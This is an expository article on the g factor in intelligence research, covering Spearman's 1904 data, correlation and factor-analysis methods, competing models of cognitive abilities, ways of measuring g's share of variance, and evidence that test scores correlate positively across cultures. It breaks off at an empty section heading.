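# The g Factor: Evidence for General Intelligence and What It Predicts at School and Work

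## What the general factor is

The g factor, or general factor, is a statistical summary of what different mental tests have in common. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do better than average at arithmetic, finding the next shape in a series and repeating back a string of digits, though these tasks seem very different. Scores on different cognitive tests nearly always correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold, and g is the single dimension that best summarises those correlations. Researchers in education, personnel selection and genetics use g routinely, but for more than a century they have disagreed about what, if anything, it corresponds to in the brain.

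### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the idea of a general factor in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). Experimental psychologists had spent years measuring how finely people could tell apart two tones or two weights, hoping to learn about the mind in general, but the results were poor. At Columbia University, Clark Wissler had found an average correlation of only 0.06 between laboratory tests and students' course marks. Spearman attributed the low correlation to poor measurement. The Columbia assistants had given each student 22 tests in 45 minutes while also recording the student's eye colour and nose shape.

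Spearman's main experiment tested 33 boys at an English preparatory school that sent most of its pupils to Harrow, an elite boarding school. The boys heard pairs of tones and wrote down which was higher. Spearman compared their results with their ranks in music and in examinations in Classics, French, English and mathematics, after adjusting the examination ranks for age. Every measure correlated positively with every other, from 0.40 for pitch and music to 0.83 for Classics and French. At a village school, he had two of the older children rank the others for "sharpness and common sense out of school", and these rankings also correlated positively with tests of hearing, sight and touch.

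Spearman explained this with what became known as the two-factor theory. He proposed that every intellectual activity draws on "one fundamental function (or group of functions)" and on something specific to that activity. A boy's rank in French would thus depend on his general ability and on an ability specific to French. Spearman estimated that the general part outweighed the specific part by as much as 15 to 1 in some activities, while in others the specific part was four times as large.

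Spearman had little evidence for so large a conclusion. He tested 123 people in all, and the correlations he trusted most came from the 22 boys in the preparatory school who took music lessons. He also reversed his view on one of his more striking results. In 1904 he rated telling two tones apart as among the purest signs of general intelligence, but in 1931 he told a conference that g plays a very small part in it. He was careful, more so than many later researchers, to leave open what the common function was.

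### Reading the numbers

Most of the argument over g is about correlations. A correlation (r) measures how closely two rankings or sets of scores go together, from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Suppose five pupils come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th in French, and the same five come 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th in mathematics. The correlation is calculated from how far each pupil is from the middle place in each subject. Multiplying each pupil's two distances and adding the products gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 8. Two identical orders would have given 10, so the correlation is 8/10, or 0.8. A correlation describes a tendency in the group, and individuals can be exceptions. Spearman noted that the best musician in the preparatory school was far from the top in his studies, even though music correlated with every school subject.

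The square of a correlation gives the share of the differences in one measure that goes along with differences in the other. That share is 64% at r = 0.8 and 9% at r = 0.3. The correlation and its square describe the same relation, and writers who want a correlation to look small tend to quote the square. At r = 0.3, people who score one standard deviation above the mean on the first measure will, on average, score 0.3 of a standard deviation above the mean on the second.

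Reliability is how consistently a measure ranks the same people when someone repeats it or a second rater judges them. In the preparatory school, two examination papers in the same subject correlated 0.86 on average, while complete examinations correlated 0.95 with each other. Longer measures are usually more reliable because chance influences tend to cancel out.

A test battery is a set of different tests that the same people take. The Woodcock–Johnson III, a widely used American battery, includes 46 cognitive and achievement tests. A test's loading is its correlation with a factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variance (the spread of people's scores) that the factor accounts for. Kevin McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, analysed those 46 tests in 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 and found g loadings from 0.25 to 0.86.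 So g accounted for about 6% of the variance on the test with the lowest loading and 74% on the test with the highest.

A validity coefficient is the correlation between a test score and some later outcome. For example, a firm might test all its applicants, hire every one of them, and ask supervisors to rate their work a year later. If scores and ratings correlate 0.3, the test has a validity coefficient of 0.3 for that job.

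Firms hire the applicants who scored well, so the scores of the people they hire lie close together. This makes the correlation between scores and job ratings lower than it would be among all the applicants, an effect called range restriction. Spearman suspected it in the Columbia results, since university students are already selected for ability.

Error in the measurements also pulls correlations down, and Spearman worked out a way to estimate what they would have been without it. To show that it worked he set up a target of numbered bands and had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbers. The bands the man hit correlated 0.52 with the bands the woman hit. But neither was a perfect shot: the man's separate attempts correlated 0.74 with each other, and the woman's only 0.36. Dividing the raw figure by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives

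0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36) ≈ 1.00

which is right, because the two had aimed at exactly the same bands. A figure of this sort is a corrected correlation. Researchers make separate corrections for measurement error and for range restriction, and a reader needs to know which ones a published number includes, since together they can change it a good deal. They can also overshoot. When Spearman applied his formula to general intelligence and the common element in sensory tests it returned 1.01 in one school and 1.04 in the other, and no true correlation can exceed 1. There is a practical limit too. Correcting for error in a test tells us about the ability behind the score, but a school or employer has to choose people with the imperfect test it actually has.

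### From two factors to a hierarchy

The first difficulty for the two-factor theory was in Spearman's 1904 data. If g were the only thing that tests share, then what two Latin papers have in common should be the same as what two French papers have in common. He found that these two common elements correlated only 0.86. Squared, that is 74%, so about a quarter of the variance in what the Latin papers shared was not shared with the French papers. He treated this extra overlap as a special case that arises only when activities closely resemble each other.

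Cyril Burt, another English psychologist, gathered more data and found many pairs of tests that correlated too strongly for g alone to explain. Such tests seemed to share a group factor, an ability broader than what a single test measures but narrower than g. Spearman at first thought these tests were not really distinct, but by 1927 he had reluctantly accepted group factors.

In the United States, Louis Thurstone devised a method for finding several factors at once, and in 1938 he proposed seven "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, number, memory and spatial ability. At first he thought these abilities were independent, which would have ruled out g. But people who were strong in one tended to be strong in the others, and once Thurstone allowed the factors to correlate, a general factor could be extracted from them. Beaujean (2015), in *John Carroll's Views on Intelligence*,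 cites earlier writers who saw little mathematical difference between Spearman's and Thurstone's methods. The two men differed mainly over whether g or the group factors made more psychological sense.

Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, proposed two broad abilities at the top in the early 1940s. Fluid ability (Gf) is reasoning on unfamiliar problems, such as completing a pattern of abstract shapes. Crystallized ability (Gc) is acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary. Cattell and his student John Horn later added broad abilities for visual and auditory thinking, speed and memory. Horn came to reject g altogether.

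Most researchers now start from the synthesis in *Human cognitive abilities* (1993), in which the American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets from seven decades of research. Carroll arranged abilities in three levels, or strata, according to how widely they apply. The top level is g. The middle level has eight broad abilities: fluid intelligence, crystallized intelligence, memory and learning, visual perception, auditory perception, retrieval of ideas from memory, and two kinds of speed. The lowest level has dozens of narrow skills, such as memory span.

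Beaujean quotes Carroll's example of a test that loads 0.6 on g, 0.5 on fluid ability, 0.4 on a narrow verbal factor and 0.3 on a narrow factor for induction. Because Carroll defined these factors so that they do not overlap, the squared loadings can be added. Of the differences in scores, g explains 36%, fluid ability 25%, the verbal factor 16% and induction 9%, for a total of 86%. The remaining 14% comes from error and from whatever is specific to that test. In this example, g is the largest single influence on scores but explains well under half of the differences.

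Benson, Beaujean and colleagues (2018) reanalysed some of Carroll's data sets with newer methods in *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies*. They concluded that he had probably extracted too many broad factors, which form the middle level of his model, in most of these data sets, and that nearly all of those factors added little once g was taken into account. Carroll's data also covered the world unevenly. They came from 19 countries, of which South Africa was the only African one, according to *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, a review of African research.

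Textbooks now usually present this structure as the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model, but Horn and Carroll agreed less than the name implies. In 1999 Richard Woodcock, an author of the Woodcock–Johnson tests, got them to accept a shared label because two test batteries then in development needed a common vocabulary. McGrew, who worked with Horn and Carroll, reports that both were soon unhappy with the label. They still disagreed about whether g belonged in the model, and McGrew recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural. The number of broad abilities is not settled either. *Giftedness*, a 2026 paper on identifying gifted people, gives sixteen for a later version.

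Researchers also disagree about how g relates to fluid ability (Gf). In *g Theory*, Linda Gottfredson, a prominent defender of g, says that factor analyses often find the two essentially identical. McGrew's analysis did not, with fluid ability loading 0.83 on g, a little below crystallized ability at 0.89. That analysis covers only one battery, the Woodcock–Johnson, which its team designed around the Cattell–Horn theory, an approach critics have called circular. The result does at least show that whether g can be equated with abstract reasoning depends on which tests are in the battery.

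### g, IQ and causes

An IQ is a score that compares one person's total on a battery of tests with the average for a comparison group, usually people of the same age. The general factor comes from the correlations among the tests across many people. An IQ only estimates where a person stands on that factor, because the total also reflects specific abilities and error. On the widely used Wechsler tests the estimate is very close, with IQ and g scores correlating above 0.95. Research papers often call the overall score general cognitive ability or general mental ability (GMA), and many use these terms and g interchangeably. In the 1931 conference transcript published in *A conversation between Charles Spearman, Godfrey Thomson, and Edward L. Thorndike* (Deary, Lawn and Bartholomew, 2008), Spearman describes g as "a score-factor and nothing more" and will not equate it with intelligence.

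The general factor, g, describes differences among people. If everyone in a town were equally good at every test, there would be no differences to correlate and no general factor to extract, though all of them could still reason, read and remember. If g accounts for 40% of the variance in a battery of tests, that figure refers to differences in people's scores, not to a share of anyone's thinking. A person's standing on g is also always relative to some group, so it doesn't show what that person can do. Gottfredson, though confident in g, makes this criticism of IQ scores, and she looked for the missing information in data on jobs and training.

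The most disputed question is whether g is a cause. A price index summarises thousands of prices that tend to rise together, but it does not make them rise, and nobody can tell from the index alone whether a common force is raising them or they are raising each other. McGrew separates "psychometric g", the statistical factor, from "theoretical g", whatever biological mechanism might produce it, and he thinks much of the literature fails to distinguish them. Horn held that only the statistical factor exists. Carroll suspected a biological basis but wrote that g might be "merely a mathematical artifact". Gottfredson considers g a real human trait, citing genetic and brain research as well as test scores. Spearman retreated to saying that g behaves as if it measured an energy. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had already argued that correlations like Spearman's could arise without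 any general factor.

### Two separate questions

This raises two questions, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is how good the case for g is, including whether the positive correlations appear wherever people look, whether different test batteries lead to the same factor, and what might produce it. The second is what g predicts, which interested Spearman from the start. He hoped to give public examinations a rational basis, and argued that an examination's value for filling a post depends on how accurately it measures, how much it draws on general intelligence, and how much the post's duties do.

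Why the parts of a test correlate is a separate question from what the test predicts, so a test can forecast school marks or job ratings well while psychologists still argue about the correlations. Gottfredson points out that a successful forecast does not prove that whatever the test measures caused the outcome.

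## How a general factor is calculated and what its share of variance means

To find a general factor, a researcher gives several tests to the same people, calculates the correlation between every pair, and looks for a small set of numbers that reproduces the table of correlations. Spearman's 1904 table had six measures and therefore 15 correlations. Software now does the arithmetic, but the researcher still has to choose a model, and the choice affects how large g appears.

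### The one-factor model

The simplest model follows Spearman's idea that a test measures g and something specific to that test. For each person,

score = loading × g + specific part

All scores are standardised to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the group. The specific part of each test score accounts for the variance that g does not explain, including measurement error. The model assumes that the specific part is uncorrelated with g and with the specific part of every other test.

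The model also predicts every correlation in the table. With standardised scores, the correlation between two tests is the average, across people, of one score multiplied by the other. If test A has loading a and test B has loading b, the product for one person is

(a·g + s<sub>A</sub>) × (b·g + s<sub>B</sub>) = ab·g² + a·g·s<sub>B</sub> + b·g·s<sub>A</sub> + s<sub>A</sub>·s<sub>B</sub>

The average of g² is 1, because g is standardised. The other three terms average zero, because the model assumes that those parts are uncorrelated. What remains is

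correlation between A and B = a × b

With six measures, six loadings have to reproduce 15 correlations, so most tables will not fit.

### Spearman's six measures

Spearman's table for the preparatory school covers four school subjects, pitch discrimination and music. The following table shows his observed correlations below the diagonal. The correlations above the diagonal are those the one-factor model predicts from loadings calculated by modern factor analysis.

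| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | .84 | .77 | .72 | .64 | .62 |
| French | .83 | – | .71 | .66 | .59 | .57 |
| English | .78 | .67 | – | .60 | .54 | .52 |
| Maths | .70 | .67 | .64 | – | .50 | .48 |
| Pitch | .66 | .65 | .54 | .45 | – | .43 |
| Music | .63 | .57 | .51 | .51 | .40 | – |
| **Loading** | .958 | .882 | .803 | .750 | .673 | .646 |
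| **Loading squared** | .92 | .78 | .64 | .56 | .45 | .42 |

The predicted correlation between Classics and French is the product of their loadings, 0.958 × 0.882 = 0.84, and Spearman observed 0.83. Across all pairs, the predicted correlations differ from the observed ones by 0.02 on average and by at most 0.06, for French and pitch. The squared loadings average 0.63, so g accounts for 63% of the variance in the six measures.

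Any three measures are enough to estimate a loading. The square of A's loading is the correlation of A with B times that of A with C, divided by that of B with C, or a² = (ab × ac) / bc. For Classics, with French and English as the other two measures, that is 0.83 × 0.78 / 0.67 = 0.97. Classics can be combined with ten pairs of the other measures, and the ten estimates run from 0.84 to 1.04, with an average of 0.93. The highest is impossible, because a squared loading cannot exceed 1, and it comes from the low correlation between pitch and music. Factor analysis finds the loadings that best fit all 15 correlations, which gives Classics a squared loading of 0.92.

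Spearman instead noticed that the measures fell in nearly the same order in every column of the correlation table, which he called a hierarchy. Classics correlated more highly than French with every other measure, French more highly than English, and so on, except that mathematics correlated more highly with music than with pitch. If a single factor produces all the correlations, this order must appear, because every column is then the same list of loadings multiplied by a constant.

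Spearman also published his own loadings, which are higher because he corrected them for measurement error. For pitch he gave 0.94, or 89% of the variance, while the uncorrected scores give 0.673, or 45%.

In the 1920s Spearman turned the hierarchy into a formal test. For any four measures, the model implies that

r₁₃ × r₂₄ − r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0

because both products equal the same four loadings multiplied together. This quantity is a tetrad difference, and nobody has to estimate a loading to calculate it. For Classics, English, pitch and music it is

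0.66 × 0.51 − 0.63 × 0.54 = 0.3366 − 0.3402 = −0.0036

which is almost exactly zero. For Classics, French, English and mathematics it is 0.78 × 0.67 − 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.05.

Correlations from a sample are never exact, so tetrad differences will not be exactly zero even if the model is right. Testing the model therefore requires knowing how far from zero they must be to count against it. Spearman and the American statistician Karl Holzinger worked out approximate formulas for this. Pearson and Moul (1927), in *The mathematics of intelligence*, found that the formulas led to serious errors and concluded that the general factor hypothesis was not proved.

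### How good the 1904 data were

The six-measure table comes from only 22 boys. In a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.51 between music and English is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to nearly 0.8. Spearman put the probable error of his music correlations at about 0.03, but the standard formula gives about 0.1. A sample correlation has an even chance of falling within one probable error of the true value. The model misses the observed correlations by an average of 0.02. Even an exactly correct model would normally miss by more in so small a sample, so some of the close fit is probably luck.

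Spearman printed his raw data, so others could check them. In 1985 the historian of psychology Raymond Fancher found a mistake in the figures for 24 children at the village school. Two children are ranked sixth for cleverness and nobody is ranked sixteenth. *Spearman's School data*, an online reanalysis in the programming language R, changes one of the sixes to a 16 and recalculates the correlations. The results match neither Spearman's published figures nor Fancher's. The correlation between pitch and light discrimination is slightly negative, at −0.02.

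The errors do little to weaken Spearman's main argument about the village school. He reported that the nine correlations between sensory tests and ratings of intelligence averaged 0.38, with a minimum of 0.25. In the reanalysis they average 0.39, with the same minimum. His formula for removing measurement error gives 1.01 on both his own figures and the recalculated ones. The reanalysis does not cover the preparatory-school table of six measures.

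### A battery that needs more than one factor

A larger and more modern example comes from a Scottish sample that took the WAIS-R, a 1981 version of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale with 11 subtests. All 55 correlations are positive, from 0.14 to 0.72. The published g loadings range from 0.83 for vocabulary to 0.48 for digit symbol, a timed task of matching symbols to numbers. The squared loadings average 0.48, so g seems to account for 48% of the variance.

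The one-factor model fits this table much less well. Block design (copying patterns with coloured blocks) and object assembly (putting cut-up figures back together) should correlate 0.70 × 0.56 = 0.39, but they correlate 0.58. Object assembly and digit span (repeating back strings of digits) should correlate 0.31 and correlate only 0.14. The tetrad difference for vocabulary, comprehension, block design and object assembly is

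0.70 × 0.58 − 0.45 × 0.29 = 0.28

about five times the larger of the two worked out above for Spearman's boys. Vocabulary and comprehension share something verbal, and the two construction tasks share something spatial, which a single factor cannot represent.

### Why finding a general factor proves little by itself

The Scottish table fails the one-factor test, yet its g loadings are all positive. A matrix theorem proved by the German mathematicians Oskar Perron and Georg Frobenius guarantees positive loadings for any table whose correlations are all positive.

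If every correlation between the tests is positive, their weights in the first principal component must all have the same sign. This component is the weighted sum of the tests that has the largest possible variance for a given overall size of the weights. The variance of a weighted sum is the total, over every pair of tests, of weight × weight × correlation. If one test had a negative weight and the others had positive weights, its pairings with the others would all subtract from the total. Making its weight positive without changing its size would turn those subtractions into additions and increase the variance, so the original weights could not have given the largest variance.

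The first component can account for a large share of the variance even when a battery measures two nearly unrelated abilities. Suppose three verbal tests correlate 0.6 with one another, three spatial tests also correlate 0.6 with one another, and every verbal test correlates only 0.1 with every spatial test. The first component still gives all six tests the same positive weight and accounts for (1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 6 = 42% of the variance. That is within the 40 to 50% that Deary gives as the usual share for g in a varied battery. However, the tetrad difference is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.35, and it would be zero if a single factor explained the correlations.

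The positive correlations are the empirical finding, and the all-positive first component follows from them by algebra. Deciding whether one factor is enough requires a separate test, such as tetrad differences, the correlations left over after removing g, or statistical rules for how many factors to keep. These rules often give a different number of factors from the one test publishers report. When Canivez and Watkins (2010) analysed the sample the publisher used to set norms for the WAIS-IV, a later version of the Wechsler test with four official factors, all but one of the rules indicated only one or two.

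Meeting the tetrad condition would not settle what g is either, because Godfrey Thomson's rival model also satisfies it. In that model, tests draw on overlapping samples of many small mental elements. Tredoux (2025) reviews the dispute in *A Gaggle of Gs*.

### Components and common factors

Principal components analysis and common factor analysis both produce a column of "g loadings", and papers do not always make clear which method the researchers used. Principal components analysis summarises the test scores, including their errors and whatever is peculiar to each test, and assumes nothing about causes. Common factor analysis assumes that each test has a shared part and a specific part, and is fitted to reproduce only the correlations between different tests.

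The first principal component accounts for a larger share of the variance than g does in a one-factor model, because the component also includes specific variance and error. If every pair of tests in a battery correlates 0.3, the one-factor model gives each test a loading of √0.3 and g a 30% share, however many tests there are. The first component's share is (1 + (k − 1) × 0.3) / k for k tests, which is 48% with four tests, 39% with eight and 34% with twenty. The difference shrinks as the battery grows.

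Major (2010), in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, measured the gap on real data from 42 tests taken by 433 people, most of them twins reared apart and their relatives and spouses. Major drew small batteries at random from the 42 tests and analysed each battery with principal components and two common-factor methods. On average, the general factor accounted for 51.8% of the variance with principal components and 40.1% with each of the common-factor methods. Principal components inflated the loadings most for tests that were weakly related to g. In batteries of four tests, a test of memory for pictures had an average loading of 0.44 with principal components and about 0.32 with the other methods, which means that principal components attributed 19% of its variance to g and the other methods 10%. For vocabulary, which loads highly on g, the methods hardly differed.

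The 48% for the Scottish battery is also a principal-components figure. Fitting the one-factor model to the same 55 correlations gives about 43%. Researchers commonly use the first principal component as g. Major cites a survey of articles published between 1994 and 2006 in which 27 of 55 exploratory analyses did so.

### Adding the group factors

When a test battery needs group factors, researchers have to decide how g relates to them. Wee (2018) describes the two main options in *Aligning Predictor-Criterion Bandwidths*, a study of how well general and specific abilities predict school marks.

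In a higher-order model, tests load on broad abilities such as verbal or spatial ability, and the broad abilities load on g. In this model, g is supposed to explain why the broad abilities correlate, and it affects a test only through them. If a vocabulary test loads 0.9 on verbal ability, and verbal ability loads 0.8 on g, the test's loading on g is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

In a bifactor model, also called a nested-factor model, every test loads directly on both g and a group factor. g differs from the group factors only in breadth, since it affects all the tests and each group factor affects a few. The model does not treat g as the cause of verbal or spatial ability. Researchers usually assume that the factors are uncorrelated, which keeps the model manageable.

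A higher-order model can be rewritten in bifactor form with a method that John Schmid and John Leiman published in 1957. In the example, g explains 0.8² = 64% of verbal ability, which leaves 36% that is purely verbal. The vocabulary test therefore loads 0.72 on g and 0.9 × √0.36 = 0.54 on the purely verbal factor. A weaker verbal test, with a loading of 0.6 on verbal ability, would load 0.48 on g and 0.36 on the verbal factor. The ratio of the two loadings is 4 to 3 for both tests, and a higher-order model requires the same ratio for every verbal test. A bifactor model lets the ratio vary from test to test. Wee notes that, with uncorrelated factors, a bifactor model with this restriction is mathematically equivalent to a higher-order model.

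A bifactor model has more loadings to adjust than the matching higher-order model, so it can never fit the same data worse. A slightly better fit is therefore weak evidence that g acts on tests directly.

### Four figures for the share due to g

Researchers report at least four different quantities as the share of variance due to g. They can all be calculated for the Scottish battery by dividing its 11 subtests into a verbal group, a group that uses pictures or blocks, and a group that uses numbers or symbols. In this model, g accounts for all the correlations between subtests in different groups, and group factors account for whatever correlation is left within each group.

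| Subtest | Group | Loading on first component | Loading on g, with group factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Verbal | .83 | .78 |
| Similarities | Verbal | .80 | .79 |
| Information | Verbal | .80 | .76 |
| Comprehension | Verbal | .75 | .69 |
| Picture arrangement | Pictures, blocks | .70 | .65 |
| Block design | Pictures, blocks | .70 | .63 |
| Picture completion | Pictures, blocks | .68 | .61 |
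| Object assembly | Pictures, blocks | .56 | .45 |
| Arithmetic | Numbers, symbols | .68 | .63 |
| Digit span | Numbers, symbols | .56 | .48 |
| Digit symbol | Numbers, symbols | .48 | .44 |

**A test's squared loading** applies only to that test. Here it ranges from 19% for digit symbol to 62% for similarities. Spearman compared tests with high and low loadings to work out what g might be. According to Jensen's *The g Factor* (1998), Spearman concluded that g shows most in tests that require reasoning about something new, and least in tests of knowledge or skills already learned.

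**The share of total variance** is the average of the squared loadings, here 41%. Deary's range of 40 to 50% and Major's 40.1% are also shares of total variance. The remaining 59% comes from group factors, abilities specific to a single subtest, and error.

**The share of common variance** leaves out error and anything specific to a single subtest. In the Scottish battery, g and the group factors together account for 50% of the total variance. The group factors account for about 9%, so g's share of the common variance is about 82%. This figure describes the structure of the test by measuring how much of what the subtests have in common is shared by all of them. Canivez and Watkins found the same pattern in the WAIS-IV, where g accounted for large portions of both the total and the common variance and the four narrower factors accounted for small ones.

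**Omega hierarchical** is the share of the variance in the battery's total score that comes from g. The total score is the sum of the 11 subtests. Their loadings on g sum to 6.905, so g contributes 6.905² = 47.7 to the total's variance. The whole variance is 56.9, the sum of every entry in the correlation table, including the 1s on the diagonal. Omega hierarchical is therefore 47.7 / 56.9 = 84%. Omega total, the share due to g and the group factors together, is about 90%.

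A different grouping of the subtests would change these figures somewhat, but the gap between 41% and 84% would remain. Both figures are correct. A high g tends to raise a person's score a little on every subtest, and those gains add up. Luck and specific abilities raise some subtest scores and lower others, so their effects partly cancel. The total score can therefore be a good measure of g even though g accounts for less than half of the variance in the subtests.

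Omega hierarchical is the figure that matters for judging an IQ score. *How well is psychometric g indexed by global composites* uses it to judge scores from three popular intelligence tests for children and adolescents. Its square root is the correlation between the total score and g, which was about 0.92 in the Scottish battery. Major's estimates of this correlation, calculated differently, were 0.92 for batteries of eight tests and 0.79 for batteries of two.

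Wechsler IQs correlate at more than 0.95 with g scores. A high correlation is easier to get in this comparison because a g score is a weighted sum of the same subtests that make up the IQ, so the two share most of their measurement errors.

### Factor indeterminacy

A g score can only be an estimate, even if the model is exactly right and the sample is enormous. Each of Spearman's boys has six known scores but seven unknown quantities (g and the six specific parts), so the equations have more than one solution. The American mathematician Edwin Wilson pointed this out when he reviewed Spearman's 1927 book. The six scores fix about 95% of the variance in g, and the other 5% could be anything uncorrelated with all six. Two sets of g scores could therefore both fit the model perfectly and still correlate only 0.90 with each other, which is 2 × 0.95 − 1. With a weaker battery, the correlation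 could be much lower. If the best estimate from two tests correlates 0.79 with g, the tests fix 62% of its variance, and two equally valid sets of g scores could correlate as little as 0.25. This problem affects where each person stands on g, but not the loadings and variance shares, which describe the tests. Giving more tests, preferably ones with high loadings, reduces it.

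## How often positive correlations among tests have been found

When all the correlations among a set of tests are positive, every test must load positively on the first component, so the evidence for g has to come from the correlations themselves. Psychologists have collected such correlations for more than a century, and critics have named several kinds of task that might not correlate positively with other tests.

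### Carroll's survey

For *Human cognitive abilities*, Carroll reanalysed other researchers' data because those researchers had used different methods. He extracted factors from a data set, allowed them to correlate, and then looked for broader factors behind those correlations.

Jensen counts 153 general factors from 142 of Carroll's more than 460 data sets. That is fewer than a third, but many of the data sets came from studies that, as Jensen notes, did not aim to extract g. A researcher who gives children ten memory tests, for example, can learn how different kinds of memory are related, but not whether memory is related to vocabulary. Jensen's minimum for extracting g is nine tests that form at least three distinct groups. Jensen, one of the strongest defenders of g, also writes that in hundreds of factor analyses of ability tests, a general factor has always emerged.

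### Samples from 31 non-Western countries

Carroll's data left out most of the world's countries, and several psychologists had argued that g might be a Western product. The British psychologist Philip Vernon wrote in 1965 that the skills Westerners call intelligence are "a European and American middle-class invention". Ideas about intelligence do differ between cultures. The Cree in Canada, for example, count patience and persistence as part of it, according to Warne (2025) in *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?*

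Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, set aside the word "intelligence" and looked for the statistical factor *g*. They searched for existing test data from poor countries where most people are not of European descent, reasoning that a Western artefact would be least likely to appear there. Fradera (2018), in *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that "general intelligence" is a human universal*, explains that a data set needed at least four cognitive tasks to qualify. The tests included translated Western intelligence tests, school tests, neurological tests and tests by local psychologists. One task recorded whether children would play with unfamiliar toys after seeing someone use them.

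The search found 97 samples from 31 countries, with a total of 52,340 people from age 2 to old age. Warne's later book chapter gives the total as 50,103, but the paper's separate counts of males, females and people of unrecorded sex add up to 52,340. Half of the samples had 170 people or fewer, and 62 samples were wholly or mainly people under 18.

| Result of the factor analysis | Samples |
|---|---|
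| One factor | 71 |
| More than one factor, with a single broader factor behind them | 23 |
| One broader factor or several, depending on the rule for choosing the number of factors | 1 |
| More than one factor, with no further analysis possible | 2 |

Warne and Burningham found a general factor in 94 of the 97 samples (97%), either immediately or when they analysed the correlations among the factors. The first factor accounted for 45.9% of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of 12.9 percentage points, which they describe as similar to results from Western samples.

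### Whether the search could have failed

Warne and Burningham chose two rules for deciding the number of factors, because the choice of rule can change the result, and registered their plan before seeing the data. Warne wrote in notes on the annotation site Hypothes.is (2019) that they did this so nobody could accuse them of adjusting the method until they got the result they wanted. They had to change part of the plan because searching by continent proved impractical.

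The search could have failed, because the analysis would have returned separate factors with nothing in common if verbal and spatial tests had been unrelated in these samples. But the search was not a demanding test of whether one factor is enough.

One is the treatment of samples with more than one factor. In the earlier example, verbal and spatial tests correlate 0.6 within each group and only 0.1 between groups. A factor analysis would find a verbal factor and a spatial factor that correlate about 0.17 (0.1 / 0.6). A single broader factor can always reproduce a single positive correlation, so this battery could count as yielding g even though its two halves are only weakly related. This matters because, in Fradera's account of an early version of the paper, the samples that did not yield one factor yielded two.

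The other reason is that some batteries were small. Four tests have only six correlations between them, and a two-factor model must estimate at least seven loadings, so a researcher with four tests can hardly find more than one factor. The sample with the strongest first factor, which explained 86.3% of the variance, had four tests. Three were written verbal tests, so the factor may be largely verbal, and Warne thinks a very strong factor was almost inevitable there. Jensen's minimum of nine tests would have excluded this sample.

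Warne and Burningham also could not compare g with rival models, because the original researchers had rarely described a plausible one. Their study is therefore strong evidence that cognitive tests correlate positively in very different societies, but weaker evidence that a single factor explains the correlations.

Warne puts particular weight on data collected by sceptics of g, since they had the most reason to include tasks that would break the pattern. Nearly all of their samples yielded g too. The paper lists three ambiguous exceptions, which were the only unclear samples in the whole study.

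### A general factor that did not replicate

Research on groups shows that this kind of search can fail. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave small groups a battery of shared tasks, such as brainstorming and planning a shopping trip, and reported a general factor of collective intelligence, which they called c. Their criteria, modelled on g, required that one factor explain 30 to 50% of the variance, that it explain at least twice as much as the next factor, and that the intelligence of the individual members not account for it.

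Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 14 studies with 1,359 groups. Woolley and affiliated researchers reproduced c in every attempt, but every attempt by independent researchers failed partly or completely. By contrast, g keeps appearing even in data collected by its critics.

Jensen also says that no general factor has ever emerged from the many personality questionnaires psychologists have analysed. But positive correlations also occur outside mental testing. He notes that body measurements show a large general factor, and so do measures of athletic ability.

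### Two studies of adults

In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 cognitive tests. All 55 correlations between the tests were positive and large, and factor analysis gave a single general factor. Tests of word knowledge, including one of pronouncing words, had particularly high loadings on this factor.

The website Clearer Thinking ran a study with far more tasks, reported in *What's really true about intelligence and IQ?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024). Each of 3,691 people received six or seven tasks chosen at random from a pool of 62, which ranged from spelling to logic. Of the 1,891 possible pairs of tasks, 1,847 (98%) correlated positively. The average correlation over all pairs was 0.41, and even the task with the weakest correlations averaged 0.18 with the others.

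The 44 negative correlations averaged only −0.07 and may well be due to chance. Since each person did so few tasks, only about 40 people on average would have done any particular pair, and in a sample of 40 chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.15.

A bigger concern is that the sample combined two groups with different average IQs. Half of the participants came through social media and averaged about 121, while the other half came from a recruitment platform and averaged about 100. Pooling such groups raises the correlations between tasks. For example, if two tasks correlate 0.30 within each group, and the social media group scores 0.8 of a standard deviation higher on both, the correlation in the pooled sample would be 0.40. Erceg and colleagues say they adjusted for the source of participants where appropriate, which would remove the effect. Even without that adjustment, pooling is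 unlikely to explain why 98% of the correlations were positive.

### The choice of tests

Critics object that test makers produce the positive correlations themselves by trying out many tasks and dropping those that correlate poorly with the rest. They argue that a general factor in the finished battery therefore results from how the tasks were chosen.

Jensen writes that once factor analysis had shown which kinds of questions load most heavily on g, test makers deliberately chose questions to raise their tests' g loadings. As a result, g probably accounts for more of the variance in published test batteries than it would in a random assortment of mental tasks.

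Test selection does not easily explain why the correlations are positive. If unrelated mental tasks were common, somebody could build a test out of them. Jensen says psychologists have tried for a century to find even a few test questions that are truly uncorrelated, and all have failed. His definition of a mental ability does not require it to correlate with other abilities, so the positive correlations do not simply follow from the definition.

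Positive correlations also appear among tests that were not chosen to produce them. Spearman's 1904 table used school examinations. The French psychologist Alfred Binet had not heard of g when he made the first modern intelligence test in 1905, yet his test was highly g-loaded. Many of the data sets from the 31 countries came from researchers with no interest in finding a general factor.

This reply is incomplete because researchers can only correlate tasks that somebody has thought of and can score. Erceg and colleagues acknowledge that some intelligence tasks might not correlate with the rest, although they found none among their 62.

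### Guilford's near-zero correlations

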